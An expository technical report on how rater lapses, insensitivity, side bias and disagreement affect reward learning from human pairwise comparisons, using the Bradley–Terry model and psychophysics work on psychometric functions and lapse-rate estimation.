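# Modelling rater lapses and noise when learning rewards from human comparisons

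## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and the kinds of error raters make

Reward learning from comparisons is used to train an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for what the system should do. A person, called the rater, picks the better of two outputs for the same task. From many such picks, a program estimates a number for each output, called its reward, and the system is then trained further to produce outputs with a high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

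Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used rewards learned from human comparisons to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Their contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and averaged three to five seconds per pair, so a training run needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Language models are now the best-known use of the method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic set-up in which workers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one of two replies. The developers kept only which reply was preferred for training, so the training data did not distinguish firm preferences from hesitant ones.

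People who compare hundreds or thousands of pairs make mistakes, both when the options are hard to tell apart and when the better one is obvious. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to observers' reports, has long dealt with both kinds of mistake. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger trace the practice of fitting curves to yes-or-no responses at least to Gustav Fechner in 1860.

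### From choices to a reward

Most reward learning rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application for this kind of data. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths become rewards through p = e^r, and the formula turns into

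P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(Δr)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and Δr is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

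Fitting works by maximum likelihood: the program looks for the rewards under which the choices that raters actually made were most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources, and the user prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose that the reward model, a neural network that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, starts out by giving the Zuma answer 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.5. The gap in favour of the chosen reply is then −1, and the probability of the user's choice is σ(−1), or 27%. Training changes the network so as to raise the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithms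 of these probabilities:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The influence of one comparison on the fit is given by the slope of its term with respect to the gap, which is 1 − σ(gap). This slope is 0.73 for the South African example and only 0.02 for a choice to which the network already gives 98% probability. Surprising answers therefore have most of the influence, and a wrong answer on an obvious comparison is about as surprising as an answer can be. If the reward is a weighted sum of measured features of the reply, fitting it reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

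Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each difference unchanged, so the probabilities and the log-likelihood don't change either. No set of pairwise choices can therefore show whether two replies are both excellent or both poor. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

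The unit of reward is also arbitrary. Raters differ in how strongly their choices depend on the reward gap Δr, and a sensitivity parameter β captures this: P(A preferred) = σ(βΔr). Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. A fit that omits β implicitly sets it to 1, so the scale of the learned rewards depends on how consistent the raters are, with more consistent choices producing larger gaps.

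### The psychometric function

Psychophysicists fit a close relative of this curve. In a typical experiment a faint pattern appears in one of two places and the observer has to say which. The experimenter varies the contrast x of the pattern and records the proportion of correct answers. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the general form as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

where ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and carries the information about the observer's eyesight. It has two parameters of its own, which between them fix where along the contrast axis the curve climbs (the threshold) and how steeply (the slope). The guess rate γ is the floor of the curve. An observer who sees nothing still has to answer, and with two alternatives is right half the time, so γ = 0.5. The residual error rate λ lowers the ceiling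 to 1 − λ, because observers sometimes answer wrongly however strong the stimulus. Treutwein and Strasburger put such misses down to failing equipment or lapses of attention. The factor 1 − γ − λ squeezes F into the room left between floor and ceiling: with λ = 0.02, the curve runs from 50% to 98%.

Wichmann and Hill are interested in F rather than in γ and λ themselves, but they estimate λ because a fit that ignores lapses can badly bias the threshold and slope. Similarly, developers who use reward learning want the reward, not a description of the rater's errors, but their problem is harder. A psychophysicist sets the contrast and so knows x exactly, whereas in reward learning x is the reward gap, which the program has to infer from the same choices that contain the errors.

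### The comparison curve with lapses

A preference has no built-in correct answer, so for reward learning it helps to plot the probability of choosing A instead of the probability of being right. The curve then needs a limit at each end. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses such a two-sided curve, with separate lower and upper lapse rates. Set the two equal, use the logistic function for F, and the result is

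P(A preferred) = λ + (1 − 2λ)σ(βΔr)

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses A follows an S-shaped curve as the reward gap moves from B being far better to A being far better. It rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the options are equal. Adding lapses compresses the curve vertically, so it rises from λ to 1 − λ with the same midpoint. With β = 1 and λ = 0.05, the two curves compare as follows.

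| Reward gap Δr | Plain Bradley–Terry | With λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 94.97% |

When the reward gap between two options is small, the Bradley–Terry curves with and without lapses are nearly the same. At a gap of 8, the plain curve predicts about one wrong answer in 3,000, while the curve with lapses predicts one in 20.

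There are two natural stories about how such errors arise. In one, the rater stops attending with probability q and tosses a mental coin. In the other, the rater always forms an opinion but reports the opposite with probability λ. Two lines of algebra show that they are the same model:

Random answers: P(A preferred) = (1 − q)σ(βΔr) + q/2

Flipped answers: P(A preferred) = (1 − λ)σ(βΔr) + λ(1 − σ(βΔr)) = λ + (1 − 2λ)σ(βΔr)

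Substituting λ = q/2 into the second line gives the first, because a random guess matches the intended answer half the time, so only half of the guesses reverse it. Choice data therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however much is collected. A single parameter can cover both a blink, which forces a guess, and a slip of the finger, which reverses the answer.

The equivalence is convenient for modelling, but papers report either number, often under the same name, which makes them harder to read. If a rater answers at random on 10% of comparisons, Wichmann and Hill's λ, the drop in the ceiling, is 0.05. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020), the "lapse rate" is the chance of a random guess, so it is 0.10 for the same rater. *Psychophysical measurements in children* also uses this convention, so a lapse rate of 5% gives a ceiling of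 97.5%.

Two more versions in machine-learning papers count good answers instead of bad ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the rater is paying attention, here 0.90. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses a flip model with a parameter q, the probability that the rater reports the intended answer, here 0.95. The 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed is a rate of random answering, which means 5% wrong answers on the easiest comparisons. Anyone who takes an error rate from one paper and uses it in another's formula without checking the definition may be off by a factor of two.

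### Four things that look like noise

Raters' choices can depart from a clean pattern for at least four different reasons. Without closer examination, these departures all look alike, because in each case raters sometimes pick A and sometimes B.

A traveller who lifts two suitcases may well misjudge which is heavier if they weigh 20 and 20.5 kilos, but not if they weigh 10 and 20. The parameter β describes errors of this kind, which become rarer as the gap grows. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers, especially where the reward gap is small. A rater's sensitivity may also depend on the stakes. In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Zhang (2026) derives the S shape from the effort it takes to tell neighbouring values apart, and predicts that higher stakes make the curve steeper and bring its ends closer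 to 0 and 1. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that better pay could change a rater's β and λ together.

Lapses are different because they are equally likely however large the gap between the options. A shopper who has bought the same milk for years may pick up the carton next to it while distracted by a phone call. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that no single answer can be identified as a lapse from the data alone. The lapse rate can be inferred only from the ceiling of the curve.

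Even the accuracy ceiling can mislead if the comparisons are not easy enough. A rater with β = 0.5 and no lapses errs on 4.7% of comparisons with a gap of 6, which is hard to distinguish from λ = 0.05. The difference becomes clear at a gap of 12, where the insensitive rater errs on about 0.25% of comparisons and the rater who lapses still errs on 5%. This is why *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only the errors that remain at the limit of the curve as lapses, rather than every error on the easiest stimuli in the experiment.

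<br>

Some raters habitually pick one side, like a taster who cannot tell two colas apart and takes the cup on the left. This habit can affect the curve in two ways. It may sway close calls, which shifts the whole curve sideways. The simulated observer in the 2020 sampling paper has a separate parameter for this shift. Or the habit may appear only during lapses. If a rater answers at random on 10% of comparisons, and 80% of those random answers land on the left, the chance of choosing the left option runs from 8% to 98% instead of from 5% to 95%, and lapses are no longer equivalent to flipped answers.

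Developers usually shuffle which output appears on which side. This stops a rater's bias towards one side from favouring either output, but the rater's choices are still less accurate. Take a rater with β = 1 whose bias to the left is equivalent to two units of reward. On a pair with a true gap of 2, this rater picks the better output 98% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average is 74%, compared with 88% for an unbiased rater. If nobody recorded the sides, the loss looks like low sensitivity. The same problem occurs in psychophysics, where *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) shows that models which ignore such biases produce spurious differences between fitted curves. One remedy is Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of Bradley–Terry, which accounts for the order within a pair and is referred to in *Paired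 comparisons with ties*.

Raters with different preferences can disagree without anyone making an error. If half a family wants Thai food and the other half wants Italian, and everyone would give the same answer tomorrow, their pooled votes are still indistinguishable from one person tossing a coin. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that every rater is perfectly consistent and judges by a common reward plus a personal bias. They show that if the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution across raters, the pooled choices obey Bradley–Terry exactly. The same formula follows from a single rater whose judgement varies from one moment to the next, so a good fit does not favour either explanation over the other.

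Disagreement among raters can also look like lapses. If 95% of people strongly prefer A and 5% strongly prefer B, the pooled answers level off at 95%, just as they would with λ = 0.05. A more even split does more harm. If 70% of raters see a reward gap of 4 in favour of A and 30% see a gap of 4 in favour of B, the group chooses A about 69% of the time. Fitting Bradley–Terry to those choices gives a single gap of 0.8, a mild preference that none of the raters holds. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that when tastes differ, an unusual answer is poor evidence that a rater was careless. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden groups among raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

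Developers can correct for low sensitivity by collecting more answers on close pairs, for lapses by including a lapse rate λ in the fitted curve, and for a habit of favouring one side by recording where each output appeared. None of this helps when raters disagree with each other. In that case, the developer has to model several rewards or decide openly whose preferences count.

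## What one missed trial does to a fitted curve in psychophysics

Leaving λ out of a fitted curve can do harm even when a careful observer lapses only once in an experiment. Wichmann and Hill show this in their 2001 paper on fitting psychometric functions, using the example of an observer who must say which of two places contains a signal. The experimenter tests six signal strengths with 50 trials each. At the strongest signal, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, but blinks on the last one, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The score at that strength drops from 100% to 98%, and the other five scores are unchanged.

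Wichmann and Hill use a Weibull curve, F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/a)^b), for the part of the psychometric function that describes eyesight. The parameter a sets the position of the curve and b sets its shape. The slopes and values of λ below are theirs, and the other two columns follow from their fitted parameters. The threshold is the value of x where F = 0.5, and the slope is measured at that point.

| Fit | λ | Slope | Threshold | Predicted chance of an error at the strongest signal |
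|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blink | 0 | 1.045 | 1.45 | about 3 in 10^15 |
| After the blink, λ fixed at 0 | 0 | 0.560 | 1.36 | about 1 in 500 |
| After the blink, λ free between 0 and 0.06 | 0.014 | 1.062 | 1.42 | about 1 in 70 |

One answer out of 300 has nearly halved the slope. An experimenter who ran the test before and after some treatment could easily put the change down to the treatment. (For the fit with λ fixed at 0 the paper prints a = 2.604. This is apparently a misprint, since the reported slope requires 1.604.)

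### Why a single error weighs so much

Suppose the observer gives k right answers in n trials at signal strength x. Apart from a constant, that block of trials adds

k log ψ(x) + (n − k) log(1 − ψ(x))

to the log-likelihood. With 49 right out of 49, n − k is zero and the second term vanishes, so there is no penalty however close the curve comes to 100% at that strength. After the blink n − k is 1, and the logarithm of the predicted error probability enters the sum. The curve fitted before the blink puts this probability at about 3 in 10^15, which has a natural logarithm of −33.4. An error at a strength where the curve predicts 75% correct subtracts only 1.4. The blink therefore counts as much as 24 errors near the threshold.

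With λ fixed at 0, the curve's ceiling stays at 100%, so the fit can make an error at the strongest signal more probable only by flattening the curve enough that it is still rising there. This reduces the penalty for the last block from 33.4 to 6.3. The flatter curve fits the other five blocks worse, but that adds less than 27 units, so the total penalty falls.

With λ free, the program can lower the ceiling instead and leave the steep part unchanged. The predicted error probability never falls below λ, so one error adds at most −log λ to the negative log-likelihood, which is 4.6 for λ = 0.01 and 3.0 for λ = 0.05. Even a tiny λ removes the extreme penalty, though not necessarily all of the bias.

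The effect is especially large in this example because the Weibull curve approaches its ceiling very fast. With the shape fitted before the blink, doubling the signal strength makes the log-likelihood penalty for an error near the ceiling about twenty times as large. Under the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the penalty grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the reward gap, but still without limit. A wrong answer at a gap of 8 adds a penalty of about 8, compared with 3 if the model allows for λ = 0.05.

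One missed trial can distort the fitted curve even when scores at neighbouring strengths are good. The documentation of quickpsy, an R package by Linares and López-Moliner, has an example with 20 trials at each of eight stimulus strengths. The simulated observer gets everything right at the fifth, sixth and eighth strengths and misses one trial at the seventh. The curve fitted without allowing for lapses is visibly far from the data. Linares and López-Moliner stress that this odd curve does have the maximum likelihood, so the software has not failed.

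### How large the bias is in ordinary experiments

Wichmann and Hill concede that their example might look exaggerated, since the last signal is much stronger than the others. To find out how much lapses matter in more typical experiments, they simulated an observer with a known threshold and slope. They varied the residual error rate from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01, used 20, 40, 80 or 160 trials per signal strength, and tried seven ways of placing six strengths along the curve. For each combination, they ran 2,000 simulations in which they fitted the curve with λ fixed at 0 and 2,000 in which they let λ vary between 0 and 0.06. In total, they simulated 672,000 experiments and about 300 million trials.

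The seven placements are easiest to compare by the accuracy an observer without lapses would reach at each strength. The figures below are converted from the values in the quickpsy documentation.

| Placement | Accuracy without lapses at the six strengths | Bias if the fit assumes λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 65, 70, 74, 76, 80, 85% | smaller |
| s2 | 55, 65, 70, 80, 85, 95% | smaller |
| s3 | 65, 72, 85, 90, 95, 99% | larger |
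| s4 | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80% | smaller |
| s5 | 54, 59, 64, 85, 92.5, 99.5% | larger |
| s6 | 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 99.5% | larger |
| s7 | 67, 72, 77, 90, 95, 99% | larger |

The errors are largest when the tested signal strengths include one at which performance is near 99% correct, as expected from the log-likelihood. With the lapse rate λ fixed at 0, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%. Threshold estimates shifted less, by at most about 8% of the range of signal strengths, and by about 4% when λ was free to vary.

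Avoiding easy trials is not a good solution. An experimenter doesn't know the curve in advance and will sometimes place trials near the ceiling by accident. The sensitivity that makes an error there so damaging also makes those trials informative about the slope. Even s1, whose easiest strength is at 85%, gave significantly biased thresholds when observers lapsed.

Wichmann and Hill call an estimate "significantly" biased when its bias is at least a quarter of its standard deviation, a common rule of thumb. With 480 trials in placement s7, the slope estimate met this criterion once the true λ reached 0.01. At 0.02, the true slope fell outside the central 68% of the estimates.

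More data makes this worse, because the spread of the estimates shrinks while the bias stays the same size. The spread falls roughly with the inverse square root of the number of trials, so going from 120 to 960 trials cuts it to about a third. The bias remains because it comes from fitting a curve with a ceiling of 100% to an observer whose ceiling is lower. At 960 trials, the bias was significant for every placement and nearly every lapse rate above zero, and the 95% interval often missed the true value.

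Estimating λ worked much better in these simulations than assuming no lapses. Wichmann and Hill describe the estimates as essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, whatever the placement. With 120 trials, the slope estimates were somewhat too high, and for true values of λ up to 0.02 this error was at least as large as the error from assuming no lapses. The estimates also became less precise in placement s7, which seems acceptable given how far off they were when lapses were ignored.

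Wichmann and Hill ran about two million more simulations to test fixing λ at a plausible value such as 0.02. This worked only if the observer's true λ was within about 0.01 of the fixed value. They considered that range too narrow, since Wichmann's own experiments gave fitted values between 0 and 0.05 even for a single observer.

Wichmann and Hill also admit that the fitted λ is a poor estimate of how often an observer really lapses, which weakens that last argument. Lapses are rare, and only those at strong signals can be distinguished from ordinary errors. If an observer with a true λ of 0.02 completes 50 trials at a very strong signal, the chance of no errors is 36%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. The same observer could easily appear to have a λ of 0, 0.02 or 0.04 on three different days without any change in behaviour. Fitted values from 0 to 0.05 are therefore compatible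 with a much steadier true rate.

This did not trouble Wichmann and Hill, because in their simulations the threshold and slope came out well even when λ did not.

### When freeing λ does not help

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, tested that claim with a large set of simulations. He confirmed that assuming λ = 0 produces significant bias when observers lapse, but he found that significant and systematic bias remained in both thresholds and slopes when λ was free to vary within Wichmann and Hill's limits.

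Linares and López-Moliner agree with Prins. They re-ran the seven placements with 160 trials per strength and still found biased thresholds with λ free. This is limited support, because they simulated only ten experiments per condition, compared with 2,000 in the original. Their measure of bias is also questionable. They define the true threshold as the signal strength at which an observer without lapses is right 75% of the time, but an observer with λ = 0.05 reaches 75% only at a signal about 5% stronger. If the package calculates thresholds from the full curve, including lapses, as its plots suggest, some of the remaining bias comes from this mismatch and not from the fit.

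The better reason to believe Prins is that the mechanism is easy to demonstrate. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a documentation page for the Palamedes Toolbox, which Prins develops with Frederick Kingdom, simulates an observer with a logistic curve, a midpoint of 0, a slope parameter of 1 and no lapses. The observer completes 600 trials at each of five stimulus strengths between −1 and 1, or 3,000 in total, and few psychophysicists would consider that too little data. When λ is fitted jointly with the midpoint and slope, the best fit has a midpoint of −0.29, a slope parameter of 1.27 and a λ of 0.066.

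The next table compares the accuracy predicted by this fit with that of the true curve, including two strengths that the experiment never tested.

| Signal strength | Observed | True curve (λ = 0) | Fitted curve (λ = 0.066) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.5% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 68.5% | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| 0 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
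| 3 | not tested | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| 5 | not tested | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The two curves differ by less than one percentage point across the tested range, while each observed score has a standard error of between 1.4 and 2 points, so the data are too noisy to distinguish them. A lower ceiling with a steeper climb and an earlier midpoint produces almost the same scores as a ceiling of 100% with a gentler climb. A third curve with λ = 0.1 fits about equally well. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible values for λ was only slightly narrower than under the software's prior.

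The experiment determines very precisely the signal strength at which this observer gets 75% right, but that strength depends on the midpoint, the slope and λ together, so it does not determine any of them separately. The documentation compares this to knowing that an animal shelter has exactly 100 animals, which doesn't tell you the number of dogs unless somebody also counts the cats.

Testing 100 easy trials at strength 5 could distinguish the two curves, which 3,000 trials at other strengths could not. At strength 5, the true curve predicts about one error in 300 trials, and the curve with λ = 0.066 predicts about one in 15. If the second curve were right, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 such trials would be about one in a thousand.

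This also explains why freeing λ can produce bias as well as uncertainty. A fitted λ cannot go below zero, so for an observer who never lapses, every error in λ is an overestimate, which makes the fitted slope too steep. For an observer whose lapse rate is near the upper limit of 0.06, most errors are underestimates. When the data contain almost no information about λ, the experimenter's chosen limits largely determine its average estimate, which in turn affects the slope and threshold estimates.

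Letting λ vary in the fit can mean there is no best-fitting curve. In small experiments, a sudden step or a flat line may fit better than any S-shaped curve, and the estimated slope then keeps moving towards infinity or zero. The software may stop partway and return a result that looks reasonable.

None of this justifies fixing λ at 0. If an experiment contains no easy trials, fixing λ at a small positive value is probably safer than estimating it, although Wichmann and Hill found that a fixed value works well only for a narrow range of true lapse rates.

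### Getting information about λ, and what it costs

In 2012, Prins proposed an alternative in which the experimenter includes one signal so strong that an observer can only miss it by lapsing, and the model sets the probability of a correct answer to that signal at exactly 1 − λ. The other trials still contribute to the estimate of λ through the ordinary curve. Prins reports that this method does give essentially unbiased thresholds and slopes.

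Easy trials take time, however, and a few of them give only a crude estimate of the lapse rate. The participants in *Psychophysics with children* (2018) each had 16 catch trials with easy stimuli. Most made no errors, and most of the others made one or two. One error in 16 corresponds to a lapse probability q of 12.5%, and two errors to 25%, with no possible estimate in between. A participant who lapsed on 10% of trials would have had a 44% chance of a perfect score. Estimating a λ of 0.02 to within a standard error of 0.01 from easy trials alone would take nearly 200 of them.

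A very strong signal can be hard to perceive, so errors on strong-signal trials are not always lapses. People perceive depth from small differences between the images in their two eyes, and they stop seeing depth when the difference becomes too large. The trials with the largest differences may therefore be impossible. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated observers whose accuracy falls again at strong signals. Every method that assumed a steadily rising curve misjudged their thresholds, with median errors above 4,000%.

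An experimenter can also supply the missing information as a prior, which states before the experiment how plausible each value of λ is. Wichmann and Hill's limits are a simple prior that treats all values from 0 to 0.06 as equally likely and excludes anything higher. They reason that an observer with a higher lapse rate needs to be encouraged or replaced. The example with 3,000 trials uses a smoother prior (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10) that favours low values but puts more than half of its weight above 0.06. Palamedes Toolbox sensibly recommends different priors for animals, young children, trained observers and students who take part for course credit. But where the data carry no information about λ, the choice of prior partly determines the slope estimate.

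Sharing one λ across the conditions of an experiment takes less guesswork. Fitting an observer's data from six conditions would normally require 18 parameters: six thresholds, six slopes and six values of λ. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, describes a model with only 8, made up of six thresholds, one slope and one λ. Every trial then contributes to the same estimate of λ. Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* makes a shared λ the default for multiple conditions, on the grounds that lapses by definition do not depend on the stimulus.

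The definition of a lapse does not quite guarantee that the lapse rate λ is the same in every condition. Lapses may be unrelated to signal strength within a condition and still be more common in a condition that is longer, duller or run late in the day. A shared λ would then be too high for some conditions and too low for others, and the slopes would appear to differ when only attention had changed. Sharing λ also helps little if no condition includes easy trials.

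Prins found that tests of whether conditions differ were very robust to assuming a wrong fixed value of λ. This is probably because the wrong value biases the estimates for every condition in the same direction, so much of the bias cancels in the comparison.

Pooling can extend to several observers. A hierarchical model treats each observer's λ as a draw from a common distribution, which is estimated at the same time. An observer with few informative trials then gets an estimate close to the group's. The drawback is that an unusually careless observer may look more typical than they are.

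Not every hierarchical model does this for λ. In *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R*, Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard tool, the generalised linear model, cannot include lapses because it fixes the curve's limits at 0 and 1. Ordinary logistic regression is a model of this kind, and so is the plain Bradley–Terry fit. They also present a hierarchical Bayesian model with lapses, which pools positions and slopes across observers but gives each observer's λ its own flat prior, from 0 to the largest value the curve's floor allows. This probably does little harm with their simulated data, because each observer completes 1,440 trials and the most extreme stimuli lie about 3.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, where almost every error is a lapse. An experiment with fewer trials or a narrower range of stimuli would lack this protection, and such a wide prior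 would help little.

### Bayesian fits instead of a single best curve

Maximum likelihood returns one curve, and in the example with 3,000 trials that curve did not show that many others would have fit as well. A Bayesian fit keeps all of them, weighted by how well each agrees with the data and the prior, so it shows when a change in λ can be offset by a change in the slope. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, did this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which randomly draws thousands of plausible parameter combinations. They found that the resulting intervals were better than those from maximum likelihood with bootstrapping, which refits the curve to many simulated copies of the data.

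Random sampling of this kind takes some expertise, because users have to check that the program has explored the possible parameter values properly. Schütt et al. (2016) note that no finite experiment fully determines the parameters, and offer a method that needs less supervision. It evaluates combinations of parameter values on a grid, which takes seconds. The software, the University of Tübingen's *Psignifit*, also uses a beta-binomial model that lets an observer's accuracy at a given signal strength vary from one block of trials to the next. If an observer's attention comes and goes, so that errors bunch together, the method reports wider intervals than a standard fit, which assumes constant accuracy and would be overconfident.

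A Bayesian fit can't add information about λ that the trials lack, and its result can be misread. A common shortcut is to draw the curve with the most probable value of each parameter, taken separately. In the Palamedes example, the values chosen this way are very improbable as a combination. They include a λ of about 0.1 and give a curve that predicts 79.4% correct at strength 0.5, where the observer scored 82.3%.

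### Choosing trials while the experiment runs

Many experimenters save time by letting a program choose each signal based on the answers so far. In the simplest version, a staircase, the signal gets weaker after right answers and stronger after wrong ones. The Psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, calculates before every trial which signal is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope. These adaptive methods avoid trials with signals that are far too strong or far too weak.

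Adaptive procedures also tend to avoid the trials that would reveal the lapse rate, λ. The original Psi method assumes a fixed value for λ, and under that assumption a trial with a very strong signal provides almost no information. If the experimenter then frees λ in the final analysis, there is little data from which to estimate it. In Prins's simulations, the bias was especially large with adaptive placement. Freeing λ afterwards did not eliminate the bias and could make it worse.

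A lapse can also make an adaptive procedure choose the wrong signals. A program that doesn't allow for lapses treats an unexpected error as evidence that the signal was hard to see, and chooses its next signals accordingly. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018) reports that adaptive selection fails when its model ignores lapses that do occur, and recommends including them unless the observer is known to make none. This adds one parameter for each possible answer, so the paper also suggests simulating the planned experiment first to check that it yields enough data to estimate these parameters.

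Refitting the data afterwards recovers some of the loss. *Psychophysics with children* compares three ways of estimating a threshold from an adaptive experiment with lapses: averaging the points where a staircase changed direction, taking the running estimate from an adaptive method called QUEST, and fitting a full curve to all the trials. The full fit was the least biased, even in additional simulations with λ fixed at zero and in others without catch trials. So a free λ cannot be the whole explanation, and fitting all the answers jointly seems to help in itself.

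Prins's own solution, published in 2013, is the Psi-marginal method, which treats λ as unknown throughout the experiment. Before each trial, the program calculates how the observer's possible answers to every available signal would change the probability distribution over threshold, slope and λ. It then averages over λ (statisticians call this marginalising) and picks the signal expected to most reduce uncertainty about threshold and slope alone. When uncertainty about λ is limiting the slope estimate, it chooses a very easy trial. Otherwise, it leaves λ uncertain. Prins found that programs designed to also estimate λ precisely waste many trials on it.

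The experimenter still has to decide which parameters the experiment should estimate most precisely. When Prins set the program to treat the slope as a nuisance parameter too, it chose different signals, and the threshold estimates became more precise while the slope estimates became less precise.

Chopin and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on methods of this kind. They simulated experiments of 60, 90 and 120 trials to compare five adaptive methods with the traditional one, in which the experimenter sets all the signals in advance. Psi-marginal and a close variant that adjusts its search range during the experiment consistently performed best. With 120 trials, their thresholds were 3.6 times as precise as the traditional method's and 1.6 times as precise as the original Psi's. They also rarely mistook observers who answered entirely at random for people with measurable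 vision. Even their more flexible versions, which allow accuracy to fall at strong signals, made this mistake only about 4% of the time after 60 trials and about 0.15% after 120, compared with more than half the time for the traditional method.

But these results provide little evidence of how well Psi-marginal handles an unknown λ. Chopin and colleagues averaged over slopes and fixed λ at 0.0175 for every method, while the simulated observers had lapse rates between 0.005 and 0.035. They justify this with Wichmann and Hill's rule that a fixed value is safe if it is within 0.01 of the true one, and conclude that the traditional method was unbiased for most of the range. By that rule, however, the fixed value is not safe for a third of the range, mostly above 0.0275. They acknowledge that leaving λ free would have reduced the traditional method's bias, but they kept it fixed because the extra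 parameter would have given that method an unfair advantage.

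## The fixed 10% error rate of 2017 and a later attempt to estimate it

Christiano and colleagues also fixed the lapse rate in advance in their 2017 work on learning rewards from human comparisons. They modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater chooses uniformly at random between the two options. They argued that people have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero even when the reward gap is extreme. Psychophysicists lower the ceiling of the psychometric function for the same reason.

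In this report's notation, the assumption is q = 0.10 and λ = 0.05. This λ is just inside Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06, so the assumed lapse rate is near the highest that a vision laboratory would accept. That seems plausible for contractors who each compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, but Christiano and colleagues cite no measurement. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that the 2017 paper does not explain the choice of 0.1. The origin of the number matters because fixing λ far from its true value biases the fit.

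Contractors in the 2017 experiments could pick one clip, answer that the two were equally good, or answer that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare. Somebody who had looked away at the wrong moment could decline to compare the clips, so the 10% error rate mostly has to cover people who had no basis for an answer and picked a clip anyway.

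### What the assumption does in training

Let g be the predicted reward gap in favour of the clip that the rater chose, so that g is negative when the answer contradicts the prediction. The loss for one answer, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log[λ + (1 − 2λ)σ(g)]

The slope of this loss with respect to g, called the gradient, determines how hard the answer pulls on the reward model. Its size is

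gradient = (1 − 2λ) σ(g) (1 − σ(g)) / [λ + (1 − 2λ)σ(g)]

With λ = 0, this reduces to 1 − σ(g), the slope under plain Bradley–Terry. Suppose the network predicts a gap of 5 in favour of one clip and the rater picks the other. Then g = −5, σ(g) = 0.0067, and the plain gradient is 0.993. With λ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.0067 × 0.993 = 0.0060 and the denominator is 0.05 + 0.0060 = 0.0560. The gradient is then 0.107, so the same answer has about a ninth of the influence it has under plain Bradley–Terry.

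| Predicted gap that the answer contradicts | Loss, plain | Loss, λ = 0.05 | Gradient, plain | Gradient, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

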